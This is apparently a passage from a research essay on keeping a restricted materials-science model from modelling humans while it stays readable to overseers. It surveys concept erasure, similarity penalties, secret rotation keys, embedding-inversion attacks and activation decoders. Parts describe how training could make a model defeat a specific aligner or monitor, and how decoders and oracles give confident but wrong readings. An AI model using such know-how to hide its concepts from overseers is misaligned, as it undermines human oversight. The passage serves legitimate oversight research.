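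The aligner's direction matters too. It predicted the new network from the old one, but an outsider would want to translate the materials model's vectors into those of a language model. With an extra column of length 100, the materials model could spread the irrelevant numbers evenly over all its coordinates. These numbers would make up 99% of each coordinate's variance, so an aligner predicting the coordinates could explain only 1%. An aligner working in the opposite direction could still recover all 100 chemical features exactly.

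Wald and colleagues don't know which features their networks learned, and they leave open whether the networks could still be stitched together. Csiszárik and colleagues found that ordinary networks with different starting weights can usually be stitched with a single linear layer and little loss of accuracy. If the penalised networks can also be stitched this way, the penalty hid much less than the CKA scores suggest.

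### Training against a blind aligner

Wald and colleagues' aligner received both networks' activations for the same images, so it had paired examples. If no linear map works even with pairs, a method that looks for a linear map without them can't succeed either. But such a penalty also hinders an overseer who wants to use paired examples to translate the model's concepts.

Penalising successful blind alignment would, in principle, avoid this conflict. An aligner without pairs can fail even when a simple map exists, as with the equilateral triangle, whose corners all look alike. Training could therefore make the materials model's representations more symmetrical, so that they are hard to translate without pairs but still easy to translate with them.

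No published study seems to have trained a model against a blind aligner, and there are practical obstacles. The clustering and matching in Dar's mini-vec2vec change in jumps, so they provide little information about which small adjustments to the model would help. Running it for ten minutes at each of 10,000 training steps would also add about 70 days. The more flexible vec2vec takes days per run and often fails by chance, and the penalty would then reward the materials model for a failure it didn't cause.

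Keeping a single aligner and updating it as the model changes, as Wald and colleagues did, takes less compute. However, the model might learn to defeat that aligner while remaining easy to align by other means. A materials model, for example, could defeat mini-vec2vec's clustering step by adding a large irrelevant signal that sorts compounds into arbitrary groups, but a mapper who removed the largest directions before clustering might succeed on the first attempt. Training against an adversary that detects a named attribute, such as the laboratory behind a recipe, has the same weakness.

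Training against an adaptive aligner would probably still be better than penalising CKA, because the aligner can adapt to at least some of these tricks. The size of the improvement depends on how many kinds of aligner the developer includes and whether the resulting model also resists kinds left out of training.

### What a fair test would require

A convincing experiment would judge the materials model by methods that played no part in its training:

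1. Train several materials models with the penalty and several without it, using the same data, and compare how often their recipes succeed.
2. Freeze the finished models and train new aligners from scratch. These should include linear and nonlinear methods, work in both directions, and be free to remove large directions or whiten the data first.
3. Repeat the attacks with language models that the penalty never used, and on every layer.
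4. Confirm that the same attacks succeed on the models trained without the penalty.
5. On the same frozen models, measure how accurately an overseer can read toxicity and how many paired or labelled compounds this requires.

Decoding has to be measured on the same checkpoints as the attacks. Otherwise a developer could report low mapping success from a strongly penalised model and good decoding from a weakly penalised one. If blind alignment drops from 90% to 10% and toxicity probes work as well as before, the penalty is useful. If both drop together, the penalty has probably just removed the information or made it hard to read.

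Kim and colleagues provide a small reason for optimism. They measured how much more the prediction changed when they masked the input features that an explanation had ranked as most important than when they masked random ones. With a CKA penalty, this difference more than doubled on two of three datasets and rose by about a fifth on the third, so the explanations had become more accurate. However, the team chose the penalty's strength partly by this measure. The explanations also used the model's own attention and gradients, whereas an overseer would have the different task of finding toxicity in the activations.

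## Training experiments that try to remove human-related information

A secret key or a similarity penalty can leave human-related information in the materials model's vectors, where a better mapping method may find it. The experiments in this section try to delete that information.

Suppose the first number in a two-number vector describes a compound's chemistry and the second records the laboratory. A quarter turn changes (3, 1) to (−1, 3), which still contains both facts. Setting the second number to zero for every compound gives (3, 0), and the laboratory can't be recovered from the result. Successful removal at one layer therefore makes the information unavailable to the model's later layers and to outsiders who work from that layer's output. The overseer can't recover it from that output either, even with a key, because the information has been deleted.

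Toxicity is partly a fact about human bodies, so a developer who removed all human-related information would also remove one of the properties the overseer most wants to read.

### Training against an adversary

Real networks rarely store an attribute in a single coordinate, so the developer has to find it first. Adversarial removal does this during training. For the materials model it would work as follows:

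1. The encoder, the first part of the network, turns each compound into a vector.
2. The task head predicts a recipe from the vector. Training adjusts both parts to make the recipe more accurate.
3. The adversary, a separate classifier, tries to predict the laboratory from the same vector. Training adjusts it to guess better.
4. The adversary's error also yields a gradient, which shows how to change the encoder to make the adversary's job easier. A gradient-reversal layer multiplies this gradient by −λ, so the encoder changes in the opposite direction and makes the job harder. A larger λ pushes the encoder more strongly.
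5. After training, the developer discards the adversary.

Information can remain in a representation even when the adversary does no better than chance at predicting it, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment of an emoji or whether the tweet mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age, with dialect as a stand-in for race. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

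In the test with sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without any removal, a classifier reached 64.5%, so the training removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's score suggested.

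One possible reason for the gap is that the encoder may keep changing how it represents race during training, so the adversary is always slightly out of date, while a classifier trained on the frozen encoder can learn a fixed representation. Elazar and Goldberg also found evidence that rare words carried some of the remaining information, perhaps because the network seldom updated its vectors for them. Information about a starting ingredient that only one laboratory uses might remain in the materials model for the same reason.

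Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn its main task. Larger adversaries and higher values of λ helped in some tests and worsened the results in others.

### Attributes that the task doesn't need

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) found similar leaks in image classifiers. Their networks learned to recognise attributes that had almost no statistical connection to the task. For example, a network trained only to distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes also represented what kind of place each photograph showed. The table compares attacks on their networks and on Elazar and Goldberg's, before and after adversarial removal.

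| Task | Attribute | Chance | Attack before removal | Attack after removal | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweet | Race | 50% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention of another user | Race | 50% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention of another user | Gender | 50% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Indoor or outdoor | Type of place | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 91.4% → 90.8% |
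| Gender of face | Identity | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 98.8% → 97.9% |
| Gender of face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 90.4% → 90.2% |

Song and Shmatikov recovered more with a second attack. They trained a separate model to recognise the attribute, then learned to translate the censored vectors into that model's vectors. This raised accuracy on the type of place from 12.6% to 19.7%, and on race from 53.3% to 59.4%, close to the result before removal. A concept mapper with paired examples could use the same approach.

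The pattern also appears in scientific data. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity. An adversary tried to identify each animal's sex and tissue, the measuring equipment and the study that supplied the data. The last two are similar to the laboratory traces in the materials data. The adversary's error rose and then levelled off, as it should if removal works, but a simple linear classifier trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about these attributes.

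Paul and colleagues updated the adversary five times for every two adversarial updates to the encoder, so an undertrained adversary is unlikely to explain why the later classifier could still recover the attributes. Training the encoder harder to remove the attributes generally reduced what that classifier could recover, though not steadily. It also made the size of the age errors more consistent across datasets. Partial removal can therefore benefit a scientific model even when much of the information remains.

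### When the probe finds the wrong direction

A developer could instead train a probe for the laboratory on a finished model, remove the direction it uses, and repeat until no probe works. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can fail even when the representation keeps the task and the attribute being removed in separate coordinates, and the attribute's own coordinates predict it perfectly.

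The problem arises when furnace temperature and laboratory are correlated. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for compounds that need a hot furnace and −1 for those that need a cool one, and the second is positive for laboratory A and negative for laboratory B. The compounds that are hardest to assign to a laboratory lie at (1, 1) for A and (−1, −1) for B. A probe that uses only the second coordinate separates them with a margin (the distance from each point to the boundary) of 1. A probe that adds the two coordinates has a margin of √2 ≈ 1.41. Standard training tends towards the larger margin, so it favours the probe that adds the coordinates, although half of what that probe uses is furnace temperature.

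Removing the direction (1, 1) then damages the wrong information. For example, a hot-furnace compound from laboratory A moves from (1, 3) to (−1, 1). Its furnace coordinate now indicates a cool furnace, while its laboratory coordinate is still positive. Further rounds can't undo the mixing, and enough of them may delete everything in the representation.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, in adversarial training, the encoder can still use the attribute when the adversary's accuracy is at chance, if using it gives the task head a larger margin. In their experiments, the adversarial method often left about as much of the attribute in the representation as ordinary training did. Repeatedly using probes to remove the attribute harmed task performance more as the correlation between task and attribute grew, and eventually reduced the classifier to guessing.

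### What linear erasure guarantees

Linear concept erasure does not require training a probe. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a method that uses labelled data to calculate which direction to remove, and proves that no linear probe can then do better than a constant guess. The proof covers all convex losses, which include the usual error measures for training classifiers.

The guarantee depends on each group's average vector, because a linear probe's average output for a group is the same as its output for that vector. If laboratories A and B have the same average vector, the probe gives both the same average output. *LEACE* shows that this makes the probe useless for telling the two apart, and that whenever the average vectors differ, some linear probe can exploit the difference.

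The eraser changes each vector *x* to

*x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − μ)

where μ is the average of all the vectors, *W* whitens them, *P* keeps only the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and *W*⁺ undoes the whitening. Suppose the vectors are already white and centred on zero, and the two laboratories' averages are (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.3, −0.4). The direction between them is (0.6, 0.8). A compound at (1, 0.5) has a component of 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1 along it, so the eraser moves the compound to (0.4, −0.3). Both averages move to zero. Among all erasers that give the same guarantee with a linear map and a shift, this one changes the vectors least.

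Nonlinear probes can still succeed when linear probes fail. If laboratory A's compounds have readings of −2 and 2 and laboratory B's have −1 and 1, both averages are zero and every linear probe fails. A probe that squares the reading gets 4 for A and 1 for B, so it classifies every compound correctly.

Nonlinear classifiers can also recover information from real vectors after linear classifiers fail. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) removed gender from word embeddings with an earlier method that can give the same linear guarantee. Removing two directions cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 50.2%, but nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender after 30 directions were removed. A nonlinear removal method designed for a particular kind of classifier also reduced that kind's accuracy to about chance. They caution that current methods protect only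 against specific classes of classifier, and that an attacker could choose another.

A network's later layers are nonlinear, so erasing a concept at one layer may not stop the network from using it. *LEACE* therefore also describes concept scrubbing, which applies the eraser at each layer in turn. This blocks linear probes throughout the network, but the nonlinear step inside each layer can still use any information the previous eraser left.

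### When the attribute helps with the task

An attribute is harder to erase when it correlates with the task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a vector can reveal a sensitive attribute. The vector may reveal the answer to the task, which is correlated with the attribute, or it may contain information about the attribute beyond what the answer provides.

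Suppose 80% of laboratory A's compounds need a hot furnace, compared with 20% of laboratory B's. Let *m*₁ be the average vector of hot-furnace compounds and *m*₀ that of cool-furnace ones. If the vectors reveal nothing linear about the laboratory beyond furnace temperature, the two laboratories have the same average within each temperature group. Their overall averages are then

0.8*m*₁ + 0.2*m*₀ and 0.2*m*₁ + 0.8*m*₀

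and the difference is 0.6(*m*₁ − *m*₀). Linear erasure over the whole dataset requires this difference to be zero, which is possible only if *m*₁ = *m*₀. But then no linear probe can read furnace temperature either. He and colleagues prove the general result: whenever task and attribute are associated, a developer can't block linear probes both overall and within each task group without also losing the linear signal for the task.

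He and colleagues confirmed the problem with chest X-rays, using collapsed lung as the diagnosis to detect and the presence of a chest tube as the attribute to erase. After *LEACE* erasure, an attack on the vectors did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which an auditor might take as a pass. However, an attacker could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. They therefore changed the eraser to equalise the averages within each diagnosis. This recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost on the task, and leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a margin set in advance. The vectors still reveal whatever the diagnosis implies about the tube.

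For the materials model, this version would leave in place anything the correct recipe reveals about the laboratory. A mapper could use that information, but so could anyone who reads the recipe.

### Nonlinear erasure

Researchers have started to measure how much task information is lost when an attribute is hidden from nonlinear probes as well. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, reshape the representation in many small steps and track how much information about the attribute and the task remains after each one. They report better trade-offs between removing the attribute and preserving the task than earlier methods achieved. Less task information is lost when the original model already separates different properties well, which more capable models tend to do.

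*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains an encoder to produce a representation that is statistically independent of the attribute, and a decoder to reconstruct the original vector from that representation and the attribute's value. Independence means that no probe, linear or nonlinear, can predict the attribute from the representation better than chance. The reconstruction requirement prevents the encoder from achieving independence by discarding all the other information too.

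If a model's representations were truly independent of human-related information, that information would be guaranteed to be gone. But Song and Shmatikov point out that independence is intractable to measure in practice, so training has to rely on an approximation, and a developer still has to test the result with attacks.

### Removing one kind of content and keeping another

In *TrustCLIP*, Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026) tried to remove a broad kind of content instead of one labelled attribute. Image-generating models can often reconstruct a photograph from the vectors of CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions. The team added a small network that alters the vectors so that a generator reconstructs the photograph badly but a classifier can still recognise the scene.

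Without protection, the classifier's accuracy was 83.4% and the perceived difference between the photograph and its reconstruction was 0.215. One version of the method raised the difference to 0.514 and kept accuracy at 82.9%. Another raised the difference to 0.80 with an accuracy of 82.8%. Random noise that moved the vectors by the same distance raised the difference to 0.64 but reduced accuracy to 12.5%, so it matters which information the method targets. In the reconstructions, people became vague silhouettes while the layout of the rooms remained recognisable.

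Performance fell more on tasks that require fine detail. When Athanasiou and colleagues connected the protected encoder to a language model, performance on questions about general content fell by 1.9% on one test and 0.2% on another. On questions about detail, such as counting objects or reading text, it fell by 11.1% and 6.4%. The privacy gain was also much smaller in this setting, with the perceived difference rising only from 0.32 to 0.39.

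The method may not delete the detail. The added network applies a learned correction to each vector and keeps the same number of coordinates, so the change could in principle be reversible. A generator retrained on the protected vectors recovered only slightly more than the original one, and a decoder of a different type also did poorly. These tests make a simple recovery less likely, but a probe for a trait such as a person's age might still work even when the reconstructed picture is poor.

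Scene recognition is also a favourable case, because recognising a kitchen doesn't require the face of the person standing in it. Chemistry and the habits of chemists may be harder to separate. A heating time of 24 hours, for example, reflects both. Some habits could be removed with little loss of performance. The popular amines in Jia and colleagues' experiments worked no better than the unpopular ones, so a model could forget which amines are popular. But Blevins and Quigley predicted the activity of drug-type molecules almost as well from guessed authors as from molecular structure. Erasing the author from such a model could remove much of what it uses to predict activity, at least on the published data.

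A drop in measured accuracy could also be misleading. If the test recipes come from the same laboratories as the training data, a model that no longer encodes those laboratories' habits will predict their recipes less well, even if the recipes it proposes work just as well. The developer would have to make the compounds to test whether the proposed recipes work.

### No labels for "anything about humans"

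Most of these methods need someone to name the attribute and label examples of it. The number of labels may not be a serious obstacle, since Shao and colleagues labelled only 5% of the tweets in one experiment and still removed much of the bias with little loss of accuracy. Listing the attributes is a bigger problem. A laboratory could label its records by author, institution, country and year, but it would also have to think of teaching schedules, local suppliers, safety rules and the convenience of round numbers. Even perfect erasure of every listed attribute would not show that the unlisted ones had been removed.

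Song and Shmatikov showed that a network can represent attributes that don't vary in its training data. They trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then tested whether the classifiers' vectors revealed the race of new faces from four groups. Accuracy was 61–62% whichever race the training set contained, compared with 42.5% from guessing. A classifier trained on all four groups did almost the same. An adversary could not have removed race during this training, because every example had the same race label. Similarly, a materials model trained on one laboratory's recipes might still distinguish other laboratories' compounds.

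*TrustCLIP* doesn't need attribute labels because the photograph itself shows what the attacker should fail to recover. There is no equivalent target for "a model of humans". Another label-free option is to penalise all information about the input and let the task determine what survives. Song and Shmatikov included such a penalty in one of their methods. Strengthening the penalty reduced what an attacker could infer but could also prevent the network from learning its task. It would also tend to remove information about toxicity if the recipes don't depend on it, since the penalty makes no exception for properties the overseer cares about.

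A developer could at least test how far removal extends beyond the attributes it targets. They could label ten human-related attributes, remove five, and train new nonlinear probes for the other five, while measuring the materials model's competence by its furnace results. If the probes couldn't read the other five either, removal might also be reaching traces that nobody named. If they could, the developer should expect attributes that nobody labeled to remain readable too.

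## What an overseer needs to read a scrambled model

Removing information from a model takes it away from the overseer too. Keys and similarity penalties are supposed to keep the materials model readable to the overseer but not to outsiders. How hard it is for the overseer to read the model depends on whether they have the key, a set of paired examples, or neither.

### With the key

An overseer with the key can undo the scrambling, so every existing tool works as it did before, including clustering methods and decoders that turn vectors into sentences. This makes the scrambled model only as readable as the original.

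### With paired examples

A similarity penalty changes how the model arranges its representations during training, so there is no separate transformation that an overseer could undo with a key. The overseer can instead run known compounds through both the materials model and a chemistry model that researchers already understand, then fit a map from the materials model's space to the chemistry model's. Decoders made for the chemistry model can then read the translated vectors.

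Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, measured how few pairs such a map needs. Their aim was to reconstruct text from stolen embeddings, but an overseer could follow the same steps:

1. Train a decoder on 150,000 public sentences to turn the vectors of a familiar encoder back into text.
2. Collect some sentences with their vectors *v* from the target encoder, and compute the familiar encoder's vectors *a* for the same sentences.
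3. Find the matrix *W* that minimises the sum of ‖*a* − *vW*‖² over all pairs. Least squares gives the answer in one step.
4. Multiply every other target vector by *W* and pass the result to the decoder.

The table shows how closely the output matched the original text on Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 100.

| Pairs | Rouge-L |
|---|---|
| None (random vectors) | 7 |
| 1 | about 10 |
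| 30 | over 20 |
| 1,000 | 38–46, depending on the encoder |
| Decoder used on its own encoder | 54 |

The result for one pair is weaker than it looks. One pair doesn't determine *W*, and the standard solution maps every vector to a multiple of the same vector, so the decoder can't distinguish between texts. The small gain over random vectors probably comes from words that many texts share. With 30 pairs, the map's outputs can span up to 30 directions, and the decoded text starts to depend on the original.

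Reusing a decoder also took far less data than training a new one. An earlier method that trains its decoder on the target's own vectors scored below 20 with the same 1,000 pairs. The reused decoder's scores fell by about a quarter when the text came from a different collection than its training text.

Later methods also work with few pairs. *LAGO* (2025), which extends the attack across languages, notes that earlier methods needed between 8,000 and 5 million samples. *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) starts from 100 to 500 pairs and supplements them with large unpaired collections. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for this. It proves that, for CLIP-type encoders, exact agreement on a small set of anchor items fixes the map between two models up to a linear transformation,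 but real models agree only approximately.

These savings help outsiders just as much, as the attacks on rotated document stores showed. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares published methods for reconstructing text from embeddings, and all of them need either leaked pairs or access to the encoder. Access is almost as good as leaked pairs, since a method called Zero2Text starts with no pairs, sends its own guesses to the encoder, and refits a linear map as the vectors come back. An overseer who relies on paired examples therefore has an advantage only while outsiders can't obtain a few hundred of them.

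### With neither

Without a key or paired examples, the overseer can try dictionary learning, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This network learns a large set of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. In the two-number model, barium carbonate at (3, 1) might be 3 units of the feature (1, 0) plus 1 unit of the feature (0, 1). A language model then generates a proposed label for each feature from the inputs that activate it most strongly, such as "carbonate" if those inputs are all carbonates.

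A rotation key doesn't interfere with a sparse autoencoder. After a quarter turn, barium carbonate is at (−1, 3), which is 3 units of (0, 1) plus 1 unit of (−1, 0). The features have turned, but the amounts are still 3 and 1. Training a sparse autoencoder balances the reconstruction error against the number or size of these amounts. A rotation changes neither the error nor the amounts, so the rotated features are just as easy to learn.

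This method needs no key, so if an overseer can use it to read toxicity, an outsider can too. The overseer's success is therefore evidence of a leak. Similarly, a developer's report that standard interpretability tools work well on the scrambled activations is evidence that the scrambling doesn't stop outsiders from using those tools.

The weak point in this argument is that labelling the features requires the inputs. The overseer knows which compound produced each activation, but an outsider who stole only the activations would have no inputs to show the language model. They might know that feature 812 is active for 3% of the items and usually appears with feature 90, but not that it has anything to do with carbonates. Anyone who has the inputs can also create paired examples by running them through another model. Keyless reading is therefore evidence of a leak to outsiders who know or can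 choose the inputs, but not to those who have only the activations.

Outsiders who see only vectors could try to match the unlabelled features to those of a model they understand. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) tested how well several training objectives do this. They trained linked sparse autoencoders on image encoders and measured whether a feature had the same meaning in each encoder. The score was 0.62 when training used pairs for every image. It was zero when training only made the overall distributions match, or only required vectors to be recovered after being mapped to the other space and back.

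A small share of known pairs made a large difference. The score rose to 0.80 when 1 in 100 images had a known partner, and it was 0.54 with 1 in 1,000. But the dataset was ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, so 1% could still mean some 13,000 pairs.

The zeros suggest that unlabelled features are hard to match, but they apply only to the objectives that Dhimoila and colleagues tried. Dar's mini-vec2vec aligned text encoders without paired data by starting from clusters. A developer could check a particular model by labelling its features twice, once with the inputs and once with only the features' statistics and another model's dictionary. If the second set of labels is also accurate, someone with the activations could identify the model's concepts without seeing the inputs.

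### Decoders that answer in words

Labelling thousands of features is slow, so researchers have also trained language models to describe activations directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. The activations replace a few tokens in the prompt, next to a question such as "Is this statement true?"

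Training used about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's hidden instructions, some were yes-or-no classification tasks, and the rest were questions about which words came just before or after the activations. Training took 10 hours of GPU time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

The oracles beat untrained models, which were close to chance, on seven classification datasets left out of training. They were much less accurate about facts that the input didn't contain. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, gave them only a name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% correctly, compared with 5% for untrained ones. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. In another test, models had learned to hint at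 a secret word without saying it, and the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations.

An overseer would have trouble knowing which answers to trust. The training did not teach the oracles to express uncertainty, so they often answered even when they had little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Such an oracle may not mention toxicity even when the activation represents it.

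Natural language autoencoders describe activations without being given a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when the reconstructed activation is closer to the original. The descriptions became more informative during training, and the finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

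Training on reconstruction alone, without labels, can't attach the right words to activations. If the verbaliser swapped "carbonate" and "sulphide" in every description and the reconstructor learned the same swap, the reconstruction error would stay the same. The correct meanings have to come largely from the initial training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training both parts on activations paired with another model's summaries of the input. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. An outsider without access to the inputs couldn't prepare such summaries.

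The descriptions also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions included false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly constant during training. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations. For example, the system correctly recognised a text about Korean historical records but named a source that the text didn't mention. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

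Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, got a worse result with other models, where the descriptions contained more unsupported details as they became more useful for predicting behaviour. Their version limits this increase by modelling the whole range of activations that would fit a description. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims too, but found that long training can make the descriptions worse for some auditing tasks.

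A good reconstruction of an activation is weak evidence that the description behind it is true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions could be matched to their own activations almost perfectly. But when a true description was compared with a fluent copy in which one, two or four claims had been falsified, the true one won only 56–64% of the time, where chance is 50%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that a description can contain enough information to recreate an activation without describing it correctly.

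Overseers can use probes to check individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) counts content as decodable only if a newly trained linear probe can read it. An overseer who gets the description "toxic to nerves" could likewise train a probe on compounds known to be toxic or harmless, and check whether its output matches the description.

These decoders would need major changes to read the materials model, because they start as copies of the model they read. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) feeds the activations from each layer into the corresponding layer of the decoder. A copy of the materials model couldn't describe anything because it has never learned a language. The overseer would have to train a separate language model to read the materials model's activations, starting with compounds that have written descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues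 cite earlier decoders that could read a different model's activations, but also a finding that models explain their own internals better than another model does.

### What each measure costs the overseer

A key takes little computation to use, but someone has to keep it secure. Every person or program with a copy could leak it. If only one person has it, other overseers have to trust that person's readings. Splitting the key among several people reduces both risks, but they must then cooperate whenever they want to read the model.

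The damage from losing a key depends on the type of key. A developer who kept the unscrambled weights can recover a rotation key from pairs of scrambled and unscrambled vectors. An overseer without those weights can still train new probes on compounds with known properties. But if the laboratory stored activations under strong encryption and lost the only key, nobody could read them again.

With a similarity penalty, there is no key to lose, but the overseer has to build and check new decoders. Further training can move the concepts, so a once-accurate decoder may start giving wrong readings without any sign of failure. Decoders may still work after ordinary fine-tuning. The oracles of Karvonen and colleagues could read fine-tuned versions of the models they were trained on, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report good transfer, though they did not study it carefully. A similarity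 penalty is more likely to break a decoder because it is meant to change how the concepts are arranged. More generally, training pressure can make models harder for monitors to read.

Checking a decoder may take more labelled compounds than fitting it. If the decoder identifies toxicity with 95% accuracy, the overseer needs about 460 compounds to confirm that figure to within two percentage points. Other concepts need their own labels. The test compounds must be ones the decoder wasn't trained on, and some should be unlike the training data, since the materials model has to propose recipes for new compounds.

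Decoders that write text need additional compute, both for training and for each use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder for a model with 27 billion parameters in a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, after the initial training on summaries. The decoder then writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so an overseer could read selected compounds but not every step of every calculation.

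### The readability gap

A measure that protects the materials model should leave a large difference between what the overseer and an outsider can read. For any concept, the readability gap can be defined as

gap = overseer's accuracy − best unkeyed accuracy

with both measured on the same frozen model and the same held-out inputs. If the overseer identifies toxic compounds with 95% accuracy and the best unkeyed mapper with 55%, the gap is 40 points.

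The gap between the overseer's accuracy and the outsider's depends on what the outsider has. When the key is a rotation, an outsider who knows which training compounds are toxic can train a probe as good as the overseer's, so the gap is zero. If another outsider has only the activations and does no better than chance, the gap for the same model is 45 points. Anyone publishing a gap would therefore have to state whether the outsider had inputs, pairs or a similar model.

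The overseer's accuracy matters as well as the gap, because an overseer at 60% and an outsider at 50% have the same gap as they would at 95% and 85%. The measured gap is also likely to be too high, since a better attack could always raise the outsider's accuracy. An outsider who has found the toxicity axis but doesn't know which end is toxic might score 5%. That should count as a near-complete leak, because learning whether one compound is toxic would let the outsider flip the predictions and score 95%.

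Several studies measured something similar:

| Study | Authorised reader | Unkeyed reader | Difference from the readability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurilenko, documents with secret rotations | Word overlap 0.67 | Word overlap 0.24 | Measures text, not concepts |
| Jha and colleagues, hospital records | Correct disease in top ten for 76–100% | 9–36% | No key or penalty |
| Chen and colleagues, shuffled coordinates | 63% accuracy in classifying sentence pairs | Rouge-L of 35 | Two different tasks |
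| He, Fei and colleagues, private search | Recall mostly less than 5% lower | Reconstruction of text fails | Two different tasks |

Kurilenko's comparison is the closest for keys because it used the same attack with and without them. The gap was 0.43, or at most 0.34 if the attacker used only the unscrambled coordinates. The closest comparison for concepts is by Jha and colleagues, who found a gap of at least 40 points between unrelated encoders, but that gap came from accidental differences rather than an attempt to hide anything.

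Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they tested is effective, but their results for one of them, noise calibrated to give differential privacy, are more encouraging. Their reconstructions from the noised vectors were no better than those from random vectors, while at the weakest setting classifiers did almost as well as on clean vectors. The noise may really hinder reconstruction more than classification, or the difference may reflect the amount of data, since the classifiers had up to about 1.6 million labelled training examples, depending on the dataset, and the attacker had at most 1,000 pairs.

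In *Transform Before You Query* (He, Fei and colleagues, 2025), a client turns a search query into a vector with its own model, then translates the vector into the server's space with a private map, which the paper compares to an encryption key. The translation is accurate enough for searching but too rough for existing methods to reconstruct the query's text. However, if the server holds the documents, its operator can see which ones the query retrieves. If they are all about barium poisoning, the operator has learned the topic without the map. The gap between what can be read with and without the map could therefore be close to zero for concepts, even though it is large for exact wording.

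None of these studies tested a network that has to compute with the scrambled vectors. A developer could measure the full gap by applying Kurilenko's comparison to a list of concepts in a working materials model and giving both sides the same labelled test compounds.

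## The restricted model as the one relating its concepts to human ones

The readability gap is the difference in how well two outside readers can read the materials model. The fourth requirement is that the model itself must not be able to relate its concepts to human ones.

An outsider with a set of activations must work out what they mean without the key. The model does not have to do this, because training fits each layer's weights to the vectors that the previous layer produces, so each layer can already use what those vectors contain. If a developer rotates the vectors and converts the weights to match, the converted weights account for the rotation, so the model does not need a separate key.

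### Why a key makes no difference to the model

Because the converted weights cancel the rotation, the scrambled network computes the same intermediate totals and returns the same output as the original for every input. If one layer of the materials model adds up signs of a person's routine, such as 24-hour heating and round temperatures, the matching layer in the scrambled copy gets the same total. The scrambled copy can therefore draw any conclusion about people that the original could.

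The argument extends to learning. Let *G* be the gradient that tells the developer how to change a weight matrix *W*. In the scrambled network the matrix is *OWU*ᵀ and its gradient is *OGU*ᵀ. A training step of size η therefore gives

*OWU*ᵀ − η*OGU*ᵀ = *O*(*W* − η*G*)*U*ᵀ

which is the scrambled version of the matrix that the original network would have reached. With plain gradient descent, the two networks learn the same things at the same speed. Some popular training methods adjust the step size for each weight separately, which breaks this equality. The copies would then drift apart and might learn at different speeds, but that is a side effect of the training method and no barrier to learning about people.

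Homomorphic encryption doesn't change the conclusion, because the server still performs the original computation, only on numbers it can't read. A key can therefore meet the third requirement, protection from outsiders, without helping to meet the fourth. A similarity penalty does change what the network computes, by making the arrangement of the materials model's representations unlike a language model's. But the materials model doesn't need a language model's arrangement to use its own, so it can still use anything it has learned about chemists' routines, however its representations are arranged.

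### Where a restricted model could get human concepts

One objection is that a model with no words has no human concepts to map its own onto. This is partly right, because a model that has never encountered the word "person" can't connect its cluster of 24-hour recipes to that word.

The restricted model could still have a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense without having a word for humans. For example, it might represent a process that favours round numbers and overnight heating, and use it to predict which recipe its users will try next. That would be a crude human model. Training would produce one only if it helped with the task, which it might well do if the network is learning to predict published recipes.

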